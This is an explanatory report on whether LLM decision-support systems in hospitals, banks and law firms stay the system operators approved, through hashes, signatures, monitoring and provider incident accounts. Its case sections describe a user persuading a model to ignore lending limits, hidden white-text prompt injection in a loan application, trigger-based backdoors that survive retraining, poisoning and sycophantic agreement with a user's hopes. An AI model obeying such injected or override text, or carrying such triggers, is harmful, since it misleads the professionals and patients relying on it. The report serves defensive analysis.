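# Large language models as decision support in medicine, finance and law: the integrity guarantees operators need

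## How language models are deployed as decision support

A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text by computing how likely each possible next fragment is, picking one, appending it and repeating the process. This lets it answer questions, summarise files and draft letters. Hospitals, banks and law firms use such models for decision support, in which the software supplies information or a recommendation and a person makes the decision and is accountable for it. The operator is the organisation that deploys the model, the provider is the company that supplies or hosts it, and the user is the clinician, credit officer or lawyer who types the question.

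The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* uses that term for software that supports the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of disease. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, lists the criteria that the agency interprets in the guidance. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it when she diagnoses or treats a particular patient. Lenders face a similar expectation. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a paper on language models that explain credit scores, points out that declined applicants in most jurisdictions have a right to know why, so the lender needs a defensible account of the score as well as the score itself.

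This kind of review checks one answer at a time. A pharmacist can read the passage behind a warning and judge whether the warning is well founded, but the passage does not show her whether the software is the same software her hospital tested. She is also unlikely to notice when a warning that should have appeared is missing.

### Three examples, and how common they are

A hospital might use an assistant to check drug interactions. A doctor enters the patient's medicines and the one she wants to add, and the assistant returns a warning, or no warning, with the supporting passage. Yaw Fellin, an executive at the publisher Wolters Kluwer, told Becker's Hospital Review that more than 50 hospitals and health systems had fully deployed the company's AI tool for clinical decision support within six months of its launch in September 2025. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey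 on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) is a better guide to the profession than a vendor's count of its own customers. In the survey, 72% of US physicians reported building at least one AI application into their practice, up from 48% in 2024. (The headline figure of 81% also counts physicians who were unsure which applications their practice offers.) The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, while only 17% used AI to assist diagnosis. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* gives a combined figure of 41% of doctors for diagnosis support and interaction checking. That figure is closer to the hospital example, but it comes from a company that sells such tools.

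The bank's tool reads the loan file and drafts a one-page credit assessment, which a credit officer corrects and signs. The language model need not compute the credit score itself. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, reported from workshops with 13 European banks that credit scoring relied mainly on decision trees, an older kind of model that is easier to inspect. In many recent proposals, the language model turns the factors behind such a score into prose. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* warns that fluent prose makes an ungrounded rationale more persuasive than the correct one. Other designs give the model a larger role. Sachan, Miller and Nguyen (2025), in *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions*, built a system that helps underwriters decide on small-business loans. Three human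 experts assessed its decisions and explanations on 70 samples over three rounds of revision.

The broadest recent figure for finance comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which found that 71% of surveyed financial firms were adopting generative AI, which includes language models. The figure for credit risk and underwriting was 54%, but it covers all types of AI and includes pilots. American banks seem more cautious. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA survey* (2026), they regard generative AI as early-stage, control it tightly, and prefer work that supports human judgment, such as document review and policy analysis, to customer-facing or autonomous uses. European banks have gone further with customer-facing uses. EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), from the EU's banking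 regulator, reports that 55% of surveyed banks use general-purpose or agentic AI in consumer-facing processes.

In a law firm, an associate asks an AI research assistant whether a clause is enforceable and gets a short memo citing cases. State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) put AI use among the state's attorneys at 62%, up from 30% two years earlier, with legal research the most common purpose, at 53% of users. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports a higher figure from more than 700 respondents, so the Texas number is probably not inflated. 8am's *2026 Legal Industry Report* (2026), a vendor's survey of 1,300 people, found that 69% of legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools for work, while only 46% of firms had implemented them. Some lawyers are therefore probably using tools that their firm never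 tested or approved, which leaves no approved version to check changes against.

### One question on its way through the system

A doctor might type, "Patient on warfarin. Safe to add clarithromycin?" Clarithromycin is an antibiotic that can strengthen the effect of warfarin, a blood thinner, and cause bleeding. The deployed system consists of several components between her question and the answer.

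The hospital's application first adds the user's question to a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see. In this case, the instructions are to answer only from the documents supplied, put the most severe drug interaction first, and give the source. The hospital's staff or the application's vendor wrote the prompt, and either can edit it. The model's provider can also place its own instructions before the operator's.

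Next, a search program looks through a document collection, here drug monographs and the hospital's guidelines, and copies the most relevant passages into the model's input. For the law firm, the collection is case law from a legal publisher; for the bank, it is the lending manual. The publisher of the drug monographs revises them, and a hospital pharmacist can add or withdraw a guideline. Changing a document can reverse an answer even if the model has not changed.

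The system may also have tools, which are programs the model can call, for instance to fetch the patient's kidney function from the medical record. Whoever maintains the record system or the tool can change what the tool returns.

The tokenizer then cuts all this text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with a number. The model uses its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Whoever holds the running copy of the weights can alter them by fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), compress them by quantization (storing each number with fewer bits), or load a different file.

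Serving software loads the weights onto the hardware, runs the computation and chooses the tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), a paper on detecting changes in hosted models, lists the set of graphics processors and the low-level code that runs on them among the things that can alter a model's output, alongside fine-tuning, quantization and edits to the system prompt. In the last step, other software processes the output. A filter may block some answers, a template may add a disclaimer, and a routine may remove citations it cannot match. The operator, the vendor or the provider may run any of these, and a filter that is too strict can delete a necessary warning, such as one about bleeding.

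At each of these points, an insider can make the change without a decision by the organisation. A hospital administrator can edit the prompt, an engineer at the provider can replace the model's weights, and an editor at the publisher can rewrite a monograph. Most changes will be well meant, but the doctor cannot tell which ones are, because the interface looks the same after any of them.

### Where the model runs, and what the operator can see

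How much of this an operator can inspect depends largely on whose machines hold the model's weights. Three arrangements are common. The operator can run the model on its own machines. It can use an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, on a third party's machines. Or it can query a closed model, whose weights the provider keeps private, through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another).

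| Arrangement | Weights | Token probabilities | Text of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's own machines | The running copy | All | Yes |
| Open-weight model, third-party host | A public copy, but not the running one | The top few, at some hosts | Yes |
| Closed model through an API | None | The top few, at some providers | Yes |

An operator that runs a model on its own machines can open the weights file, compare it with the one it approved, and configure the serving software to report probabilities. Sachan and colleagues recommend local deployment for this kind of control. They used it in their loan system to set limits on two measures of the model's uncertainty, within which an output could be accepted. Local hosting requires hardware and skilled staff, and it does not protect against a bad update from a document supplier. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance,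 39% of traditional financial institutions relied on their own premises or a local cloud for infrastructure, compared with 23% of fintechs. Mixed arrangements are also common. The banks that Singh and colleagues describe generally built their credit and fraud models in house but often hosted them in outside clouds.

When a third party hosts a model whose weights are public, the operator can run its own copy, at least for a test, and compare the answers with the host's. It cannot inspect the file on the host's machine. The host may have compressed the model to save money or recently updated its serving software.

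With a closed API, the operator also has no reference copy and can compare today's answers only with answers it recorded earlier. Some providers return token probabilities with the text, but usually only for the most likely tokens. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), a watermarking paper that surveys these interfaces, finds that commercial APIs commonly stop at 20 tokens or fewer. Other providers return only text. These limits are serious because so much use depends on outside models. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of financial firms had internal workflows built on external foundation models, and 76% used OpenAI as a provider. In the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (2026), European Central Bank supervisor Machado said that generative systems often come from a small number of major providers and rest on models "not fully transparent to users".

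Many operators see even less because they buy a finished product. A law firm that subscribes to a research assistant may not control the prompt or the document collection, and its supplier may rent the model from another company. An attorney who uses ChatGPT in a browser, as 63% of the AI users in the State Bar of Texas survey do, normally sees only the text of the reply.

### Terms from statistics and cryptography

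The same system can give two different answers to the same question on the same afternoon, because serving software normally chooses each token by sampling, a weighted random draw. Suppose that after "This combination is" the model assigns probability 0.7 to "dangerous", 0.2 to "risky" and 0.1 to "safe". Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens those odds. If the model's raw score for token *i* is *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, the probability of drawing that token is

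*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

If the probabilities above hold at *T* = 1, lowering *T* to 0.5 raises "dangerous" to about 0.91 and cuts "safe" to about 0.02, while raising *T* to 2 gives about 0.52 and 0.20. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token. Small variations remain even then, because the computed probabilities fluctuate in real-world serving, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* notes.

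Token probabilities usually reach the operator as logarithms, or logprobs, so 0.7 becomes about −0.36. Logprobs carry far more information than the text does. For example, a silent change, one that the operator neither approved nor heard about, might lower the probability of "dangerous" from 0.7 to 0.6. A single logprob could reveal this if the shift exceeded the usual fluctuation. An operator that saw only the text would have to ask the question many times to distinguish the shift from chance.

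Any test for such a change has a false-alarm rate, which is the chance that it flags an unchanged system, and a power, which is the chance that it flags a changed one. Suppose the hospital puts 100 interaction questions to its assistant each month. The approved system gets 5% wrong on average, and the hospital raises an alarm at 10 errors or more. If the errors are independent, the false-alarm rate is about 3%. But if the true error rate has doubled to 10%, the power is only about 55%, so the test misses the change nearly half the time. With 400 questions and an alarm at 29 errors, the false-alarm rate stays near 3% and the power rises above 97%. Repeating a test makes a false alarm more likely. Over ten monthly runs on an unchanged system, the 100-question test has about a one-in-four chance of raising at least one.

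Files are easier to compare than behaviour. A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length string computed from a file. The common SHA-256 function gives 64 characters whether the file holds a one-line prompt or the full set of weights. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The hospital can therefore record the hash of each approved component and recompute it later to check for changes. A mismatch shows that a file has changed but not whether the change matters, so correcting a comma in a guideline breaks the match just as deleting a warning does.

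A digital signature also identifies the signer, who holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The publisher of the drug monographs signs each release with the secret key, and the hospital uses the public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those files. The signature is valid even if the publisher signs a monograph with the wrong dose in it.

### January and November

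In the American Medical Association survey, 88% of physicians rated it important that a trusted entity validate a tool's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time. Hospitals are poorly placed to do this monitoring. In TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026*, Holly Wiberg of Carnegie Mellon University observes that systems built on language models are revised often and so need continuing checks. Ashish Atreja, a former chief information officer of UC Davis Health, says in the same article that most organisations cannot monitor their models continuously. This is one person's impression, not a count, but it is consistent with how little operators can see of a system that runs on someone else's machines.

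Suppose a hospital tests its assistant in January, records the results and approves it. By November, the publisher has issued new monographs, the provider has updated its servers, and someone may have edited the prompt. If a doctor then asks about warfarin and gets a confidently worded answer, the January results may no longer justify relying on it.

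## What integrity means, and how it differs from protection against malicious users

A doctor who asks an assistant about warfarin in November needs to know whether it is still the system the hospital tested in January. In computer security, this property is called integrity. A deployed system has integrity if it is the system the operator approved, or differs from it only by changes the operator authorised. This definition adapts older ones, which disagree on points that decide real cases, such as whether an honest mistake counts as a violation.

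### Where the definition comes from

In the 1970s, computer security in the US military was mainly about controlling who could read secret information. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force, addressed the separate problem of who could change information. One of its examples was a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs need to read it, while the logistics programs that would run in a national emergency depend on its being right. A single secrecy level cannot protect such a database, because everyone should be able to read it but almost no one should be able to alter it.

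Under Biba's definition, a system has integrity if people can trust it to keep to a well-defined code of behaviour, whether or not the code is a good one. Someone first determines by other means that the system performs properly, and integrity then means that nobody can corrupt it into performing differently. In the hospital, the January test is that first determination. If the test was careless, a system with perfect integrity will keep any faults the test missed.

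The report also gives the idea a formal shape. Every subject (an active element, such as a program) and every object (a passive one, such as a file) has an integrity level. Under one of Biba's policies, the low-water mark, a program that reads a file drops to the file's level if that level is lower than its own:

il′(*s*) = min(il(*s*), il(*o*)).

Here il(*s*) is the program's level before it reads, il(*o*) is the file's level, and il′(*s*) is the program's level afterwards. The program may modify only objects at or below its own level. Suppose one program reads file A and writes to file B, and another reads B and writes to C. After reading A, the first program's level is no higher than A's, so B's level cannot be higher than A's either. By the same reasoning, C's level cannot be higher than B's. However many programs pass the information along, it never reaches an object of higher integrity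 than the one it came from. But a program that reads a lower-level file can lose the ability to modify files it needs to update, which Biba acknowledged as a serious problem.

Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, argued that businesses care more about the integrity of their data than about its disclosure. A workshop followed within months, and NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* lists the elements of their proposal as well-formed transactions, separation of duties and an audit trail. Well-formed transactions let a clerk change an account only through a procedure that keeps the books consistent, such as one that matches every debit with a credit. Separation of duties prevents one person from completing a sensitive change alone, and the audit trail shows who did what.

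Clark and Wilson's approach suits hospitals and banks better than Biba's levels do, because it ties authorisation to a procedure as well as to a person's rank. Under this approach, an administrator who has the password to the system prompt is not entitled to decide alone what the prompt says. A pharmacist might propose the edit, a colleague approve it, and the software log it.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the current US definition in its glossary entry *integrity*. The main wording, taken from federal law, is "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", which includes ensuring that information is authentic and that its sender cannot later deny sending it. This definition covers data, while NIST's *system integrity* also covers the machine, requiring that a system perform its intended function "free from unauthorized manipulation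 of the system, whether intentional or accidental". Biba was primarily concerned with malicious attack. The wider wording is better for operators because a deleted dose is missing whether someone removed it by mistake or out of spite.

Definitions of integrity differ in which parts of a system they cover. *Integrity (glossary)* (2025), an entry in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, quotes an international standard that covers programs as well as data. An article from ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, takes a broader view for AI. It includes prompts, search indexes and the surrounding code along with the weights, on the principle that anything able to change the output belongs in the chain of trust. A hospital that checks only the weights would miss an edited prompt.

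### Correctness, reliability, confidentiality and alignment

Some definitions of integrity combine several of these properties. The ATIS telecommunications glossary entry *integrity* includes the logical correctness and reliability of the operating system, but notes that formal security work uses the word more narrowly, to mean protection against unauthorised modification. The narrow sense is more useful to an operator because each property needs different evidence.

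Correctness, unlike integrity, is about whether the answers are right. If an engineer at the provider quietly installs a newer model that misses fewer drug interactions, the answers improve, but the hospital is now running a system it never approved. More often, a system's integrity is intact but some of its answers are wrong. An approved assistant that got 5% of the test questions wrong in January, and hasn't been changed since, will probably get about as many wrong in November.

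Reliability means that the service stays up and behaves consistently, whether or not it is running the approved model. If someone substitutes a small, cheap model, the service may still answer every request in half a second and never fail. The approved model may itself be unreliable, timing out regularly or giving different answers to the same question because of sampling.

*Identifying and Protecting Assets Against Ransomware and Other Destructive Events* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020) defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure. A law firm's assistant might preserve confidentiality by running in a sealed environment that no client document ever leaves, yet lose integrity because someone inside has rewritten its prompt. Conversely, an assistant that is unchanged since its approval might breach confidentiality by showing one client's memo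 to lawyers who act for another. *Integrity*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides on Biba's model, notes that a program must read a secret to leak it, but can introduce bad data without reading anything. Restricting what people may see therefore does little for integrity, and the operator has to place some trust in everyone who can write to the system.

Integrity is also separate from alignment, the degree to which a model pursues the aims that its developers and operators intend. A provider could replace one well-aligned model with another that follows the bank's aims equally well, but the bank would no longer be using the system it tested. Conversely, the approved model might tend to agree with whatever the credit officer seems to hope for. If the bank's tests missed this tendency, no comparison with the approved baseline would reveal it, because the model has not changed.

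### The case for a separate guarantee

The argument that operators need to check integrity in its own right has three premises.

1. The operator trusts the system because of tests on one particular system.
2. The results of those tests carry over to later answers only while the system stays the same in the respects that matter.
3. Defences against malicious users inspect requests, not the system that answers them.

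Therefore the operator needs separate evidence that the system has stayed the same.

The premise about tests describes careful operators better than typical ones. A law firm whose associates use a chatbot that nobody there has tested is relying on a brand name or habit. The argument gives that firm no reason to look for changes, because it has no test results that a change could invalidate. It would do better to test the chatbot first. Reading the source passage behind each answer can't replace testing, because when an answer leaves out a warning, it cites no passage for the missing warning that a reader could check.

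The premise about carrying over depends heavily on what counts as "the respects that matter". Identical files guarantee more than the operator needs, but nobody has a complete list of harmless changes, so in practice an operator starts by requiring identical files and then decides which differences to accept.

A more radical objection is that the system need not stay the same if the operator monitors what it does. A hospital, for example, monitors a pharmacist's work without requiring proof that she has not changed since it hired her. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) takes this approach to language models in autonomous systems. It treats the model as an opaque component and proposes runtime verification, in which a separate program checks the system's behaviour against stated rules while it runs. One tool it describes, RvLLM, checks each response against safety constraints and makes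 the model retry or abstain if the response violates them. Runtime integrity verification, despite its similar name, compares the running system with the approved one.

The objection is a good one where results come quickly and are easy to score. A bank that uses a model to copy figures from tax returns, and has a clerk check a sample each day, can probably tolerate a change of model. But in the hospital, the events that matter are rare. Suppose patients whose prescriptions went through the assistant suffer two serious bleeds a month on average, and an unannounced change of model doubles the rate to four. If the bleeds are independent and the hospital raises an alarm at six or more in a month, it will have a false alarm in just under 2% of months without a change. After the change, though, it will still see fewer than six bleeds in nearly four months out of five, and so raise no alarm, while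 patients suffer two extra bleeds a month on average. Problems with loan decisions can take even longer to detect, because a borrower may take years to default.

When the alarm sounds, the hospital still has to find the cause. Its patients may be sicker, its doctors may prescribe differently, or the assistant may have changed. Evidence that the assistant is the same would immediately rule out the last explanation.

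The monitor also needs protection. Biba's report sets three requirements for a reference monitor, the component that decides whether a program may access a file: it must handle every access, it must be tamper-proof, and it must provably enforce the policy. The second requirement also applies to a program that checks a model's answers. If someone loosens a threshold in that program, it will pass bad answers without warning. Monitoring therefore shifts the need to stay unchanged from the model to the checking program. This can be a gain, because a few hundred lines of rules are much easier to inspect than billions of weights.

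Some defences against malicious users can also stop harmful output from a model that someone has tampered with. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy of attacks and defences (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines a direct prompting attack as one by the system's main user, who often wants it to produce something its owner has forbidden. Some defences act on the user's request, for example by marking it off from the system's own instructions or paraphrasing it before the model receives it. Others examine the answer, such as a second model that classifies it and ends the conversation if it is harmful. Such a filter will stop dangerous instructions whether a clever user extracted them or someone replaced the model with one that never refuses.

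Defences against malicious users inspect requests and answers for content that someone has decided to forbid. "No significant interaction" is the right answer to many questions about drugs, so a filter that looks for harmful material has no basis for blocking it when it is wrong. Vassilev and colleagues add that detection systems can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard.

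Security research has also examined the system behind the answers. *Totem* (2026), a preprint on checking models with test questions, claims that existing tools guard only against malicious users, but earlier work on auditing and verified inference contradicts this. The NIST taxonomy also recommends cryptographic hashes for training data that developers download.

The conclusion still holds under the corrected premise for an operator, such as the hospital or the bank, whose worst errors look like ordinary answers and who learns of outcomes late or rarely. A law firm whose associates read every cited case is less exposed, at least for the cases the memo cites.

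### The two kinds of protection compared

In the table, a manifest is a list of the system's components with a hash of each, attestation is signed evidence of what a machine is running, and a probe is a test question the operator sends to the running system.

| | Protection against malicious users | Integrity verification |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected party | The person who types the request | Anyone who can change the system, including by honest mistake |
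| What is inspected | Requests and answers | Components, machines, and behaviour compared with the approved baseline |
| What counts as failure | The system produces forbidden content or reveals restricted information | The running system differs from the approved one without authorisation |
| Typical tools | Training to refuse, input and output classifiers, query limits, account bans | Manifests, signatures, attestation, probes |
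| What it misses | A changed system that gives ordinary-looking wrong answers | Misuse of the approved system, and faults it had when approved |

Protection against malicious users can also conflict with integrity checks. Vassilev and colleagues list withholding token probabilities and capping the number of queries among the measures that make attacks harder. But an operator with no access to the weights needs token probabilities and enough queries to detect a silent change, so a provider that tightens its API against attackers may make it harder for a hospital to check the provider. The same taxonomy mentions vetting users and organisations, which suggests that a provider could reduce this conflict by giving fuller access to operators whose identity it has confirmed.

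### Six cases

**A user tries to talk the model out of its rules.** A credit officer tells the assistant to ignore the limits in the lending manual and rate her client as low risk, and it complies. No component has changed since the bank approved the system, which was already open to this kind of persuasion, so the remedy is a defence against such instructions or a better test before approval.

If a system learns from its users, however, an attack on the rules can turn into tampering, because one user's words help shape the model that answers the next. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Vassilev and colleagues give as an early real-world case of poisoning, updated itself from conversations on Twitter in 2016. Microsoft took it down within a day because users had corrupted it. ISACA's article warns that the same can happen more slowly when a company retrains a model on unfiltered user input.

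**A retrieved document contains hidden instructions.** A company applying for a loan adds white text to a white page of its business plan, instructing any AI system that reads the plan to describe the company as low risk. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so text in a document can act as a command. The attacker is a third party, and the user, a credit officer who asked an honest question, is a victim.

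Sources classify the attack differently. Vassilev and colleagues call it an integrity violation whenever it makes a system work against its intended objectives, even if every component is as the operator left it. According to ISACA's article, the model may be intact in such cases while the system around it is not. Under the definition used here, whether the attack violates integrity depends on where the document is. An attacker who adds it to the hospital's approved collection of guidelines has changed the deployed system, and a manifest of the collection will reveal the addition. A single crafted file can be enough to steer a model's output, as in the Phantom attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe. The loan applicant's plan, however, is an input that the bank expects to be new each time. It leaves the approved system unchanged, so every integrity check will pass.

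Biba's levels deal with both versions, since a program that reads an untrustworthy file drops to the file's level wherever the file came from. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) applies similar labels to agents, models that carry out tasks by calling tools. An integrity label records which sources have influenced the agent's data. Once the agent has read a page from an untrusted site, any attempt to write to a destination that requires the user's own level of integrity fails with an error.

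This approach suits an agent that sends messages better than an assistant that drafts assessments. The loan assistant must read what the applicant wrote, so a strict rule would give every assessment the applicant's integrity level and block it. The system could still label the passages the applicant supplied so that the credit officer can judge them herself. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that current defences do not fully protect against prompt injection and that designers may have to assume it will sometimes succeed.

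**A provider compresses the model to save money.** Nobody here is malicious and no request looks unusual, so defences aimed at users won't detect the change. If the operator neither approved the compression nor heard of it, integrity has failed, even if the answers are as good as before. The case is less clear if the contract lets the provider alter how it serves the model whenever it likes. The operator has then arguably authorised the compression in advance, without knowing when it will happen or how severe it will be. Integrity formally holds, but the hospital can no longer infer much from the January test results about the model it is using.

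**An insider edits the system prompt.** A hospital administrator deletes the instruction to put the most severe drug interaction first, because doctors have complained that the answers are alarming. She logs in with a valid password, so access control does not stop her, and the doctors' questions have not changed. This is clearly a failure of integrity, and the one that Clark and Wilson's separation of duties fits best. The administrator may also be a doctor who uses the assistant every morning. The operator needs to distinguish between her asking the system a question and her altering it, and will miss this failure if it sorts people into trusted staff and suspect outsiders.

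**The weights held hidden behaviour when the operator approved them.** Someone has trained the model to give a favourable rating whenever a certain company name appears, and the bank's tests did not include that name. The file that runs in November is the file the bank approved, so its hash matches and integrity holds. Biba foresaw this limit and left faults in the original system to program verification rather than his policies. Further training by the bank may not remove the behaviour, since Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which such behaviour survived fine-tuning and additional safety training.

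Whether integrity failed depends on whose baseline is used. If an attacker altered the weights on their way from the developer to the bank, the running model differs from the one the developer released, and checking the developer's signature could have exposed the change before approval. If the developer unknowingly trained on poisoned data, the signature is valid even though the model is faulty.

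Suppose new evidence leads a medical society to lower a recommended dose, but a hospital's collection still holds the old guideline. This is data drift, in which the system falls behind changes in the world. The system's integrity, in the sense used here, is perfect, but its answer is out of date. The hospital has to make an authorised change to correct it, so a policy of freezing everything would protect integrity but leave patients exposed to outdated advice.

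This would be a failure under older senses of the word. NIST's glossary includes a US Defense Department definition under which computerised data has integrity only while it matches its source documents. It also gives a definition from satellite navigation, in which integrity measures how far users can trust the information to be correct and includes timely warnings when they should not use it. A hospital would want such warnings too, but they would have to come from someone who follows the guidelines, because a comparison with the January baseline would show no problem.

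## How a deployed system changes without the operator's decision

Suppose the hospital's assistant gets more drug-interaction questions wrong in November than it did in January. Someone may have changed the system. Or the system may be the same while the patients, drugs or guidelines have changed, which is data drift. Or nothing may have changed, and the extra errors are due to chance. People use the word "drift" for all of these, which is a problem because the remedies differ. New guidelines won't fix a system that a provider has misconfigured, and a hospital that investigates every chance rise in errors will soon stop investigating.

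### Six changes at one provider

Outsiders rarely learn exactly what changed inside a hosted model, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two unusually detailed accounts. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers infrastructure faults in August and September 2025. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers changes in March and April 2026 to the company's programming assistant, Claude Code, and to two related products. No outside party audited either account, but in both Anthropic admits mistakes it could have kept quiet.

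| What changed | Began | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September, after 30 days; the fix reached every platform by 18 September |
| Unlikely tokens received high probabilities | 25 August 2025 | 2 September, after 8 days |
| The software sometimes dropped the likeliest token | 25 or 26 August 2025 (the postmortem gives both dates) | 4 September for the Haiku 3.5 model, 12 September for Opus 3 |
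| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April, after 34 days |
| Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April, after 15 days |
| A new line in the system prompt limited the length of answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April, after 4 days |

The misrouting fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming version able to take in a million tokens at once. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spreads traffic across its servers raised the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. A conversation that had reached a wrong server tended to return to it, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests for the model through Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% through Google's.

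A monthly test would probably have missed this misrouting. If 0.8% of requests independently go to the wrong servers, there is a 45% chance that none of the hospital's 100 test questions is among them. Even if the hospital ran its test during the worst hour, with 16 of the 100 questions going to the wrong servers and the error rate on those questions doubling from 5% to 10%, it would expect 5.8 errors instead of 5. Its alarm, set at 10 errors, would go off about 6% of the time, compared with about 3% for an unchanged system.

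The fault that gave unlikely tokens high probabilities was easier to spot because it put Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English answers. A dropped token is more worrying for a doctor because the answer can still look normal. Anthropic's serving software saved time by using an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and a compiler bug sometimes made that method return completely wrong results. In the earlier example of token probabilities, dropping "dangerous" would raise the chance of "safe" from one in ten to one in three. Anthropic had worked around a related problem in December 2024. It removed the workaround in August 2025 because its engineers believed they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had been hiding the deeper bug.

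Users noticed the decline first and began complaining in early August. Anthropic could not tell these complaints from ordinary ones and opened its investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in traffic. Anthropic announced on 12 September, in a public incident notice titled *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes. It published the technical explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the misrouting began.

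Anthropic also stated that it never lowers a model's quality because of demand or server load. This may well be true, but during those six weeks a hospital could not tell whether a drop in quality came from a bug or from a deliberate effort to save computing power.

The 2026 changes were in the product built around the model. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering, because long reasoning made the interface seem frozen. Its own tests had shown that answers would be slightly less intelligent, and it accepted this in return for speed. Anthropic told users about the change in a dialog box, so it was not strictly silent. Users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic eventually reversed the change.

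A bug caused the lost reasoning. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, but the software kept clearing it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by the company's own staff. Engineers needed over a week to find the cause because the bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. A bank that tests its assistant by opening a new session for every question would miss this kind of fault, even if a credit officer who leaves a loan file open over lunch would encounter it every day.

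The prompt line set limits of 25 words for text between tool calls and 100 words for final answers, unless the task required more. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and saw no decline. After the complaints, it ran broader evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. A drop that small is easy to miss, and whether it matters depends on the work. A 100-word limit could do more harm to a legal memo, where the exceptions tend to come at the end.

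After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. In 2026 it again credited users' reports with allowing it to find the problems, which were in a different layer this time. The layer determined which operators were exposed. A bank that sent its own prompts through the API was exposed to the 2025 faults but not to the 2026 changes. Neither account mentions a change to any model's weights, so an operator who checked only a hash of the weights would probably have seen a match throughout.

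### Edited prompts and new versions

Everyone who made those changes at Anthropic was apparently entitled to make them, but xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, reported unauthorised changes in 2025. In February, users found that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources claiming that Donald Trump or xAI's owner, Elon Musk, spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had added the line without asking for approval. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised edit to the prompt and bypassed its review process. In July, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages, xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the model. The update was active for 16 hours and made Grok echo extremist posts by X users.

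These incidents came to light quickly because the output was bizarre and public. If a hospital administrator deleted the instruction to put the most severe drug interaction first, the output would be neither. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts, which lets outsiders object to a bad instruction. But publishing a prompt does not show that the running system uses it, and it did not prevent the failure in July.

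New versions of a model are the most familiar kind of change. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. Critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected that the drop for code was mostly due to formatting. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted these as errors even when the code inside was sound.

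The objection is right about the model's ability, but an operator may care about format too. If the bank's software reads the risk rating from the first line of the answer, a new version that opens with a polite sentence will break the software, however good the model's judgment is. The models in that study are long obsolete, so its figures don't apply to current systems, but it is still difficult to tell a worse answer from one that is just arranged differently.

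A new version of a model can also drop a behavior that an operator relied on. Morton, in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*, describes research led by Roxana Daneshjou of Stanford, which found that medical disclaimers in publicly available models' answers to questions about imaging declined significantly between 2022 and 2025. A clinic that relied on the model to tell patients to consult a doctor would have lost that sentence at some upgrade, without anyone at the clinic deciding to remove it. It would be safer for the clinic's own software to add the sentence.

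### When the world changes and the system stays the same

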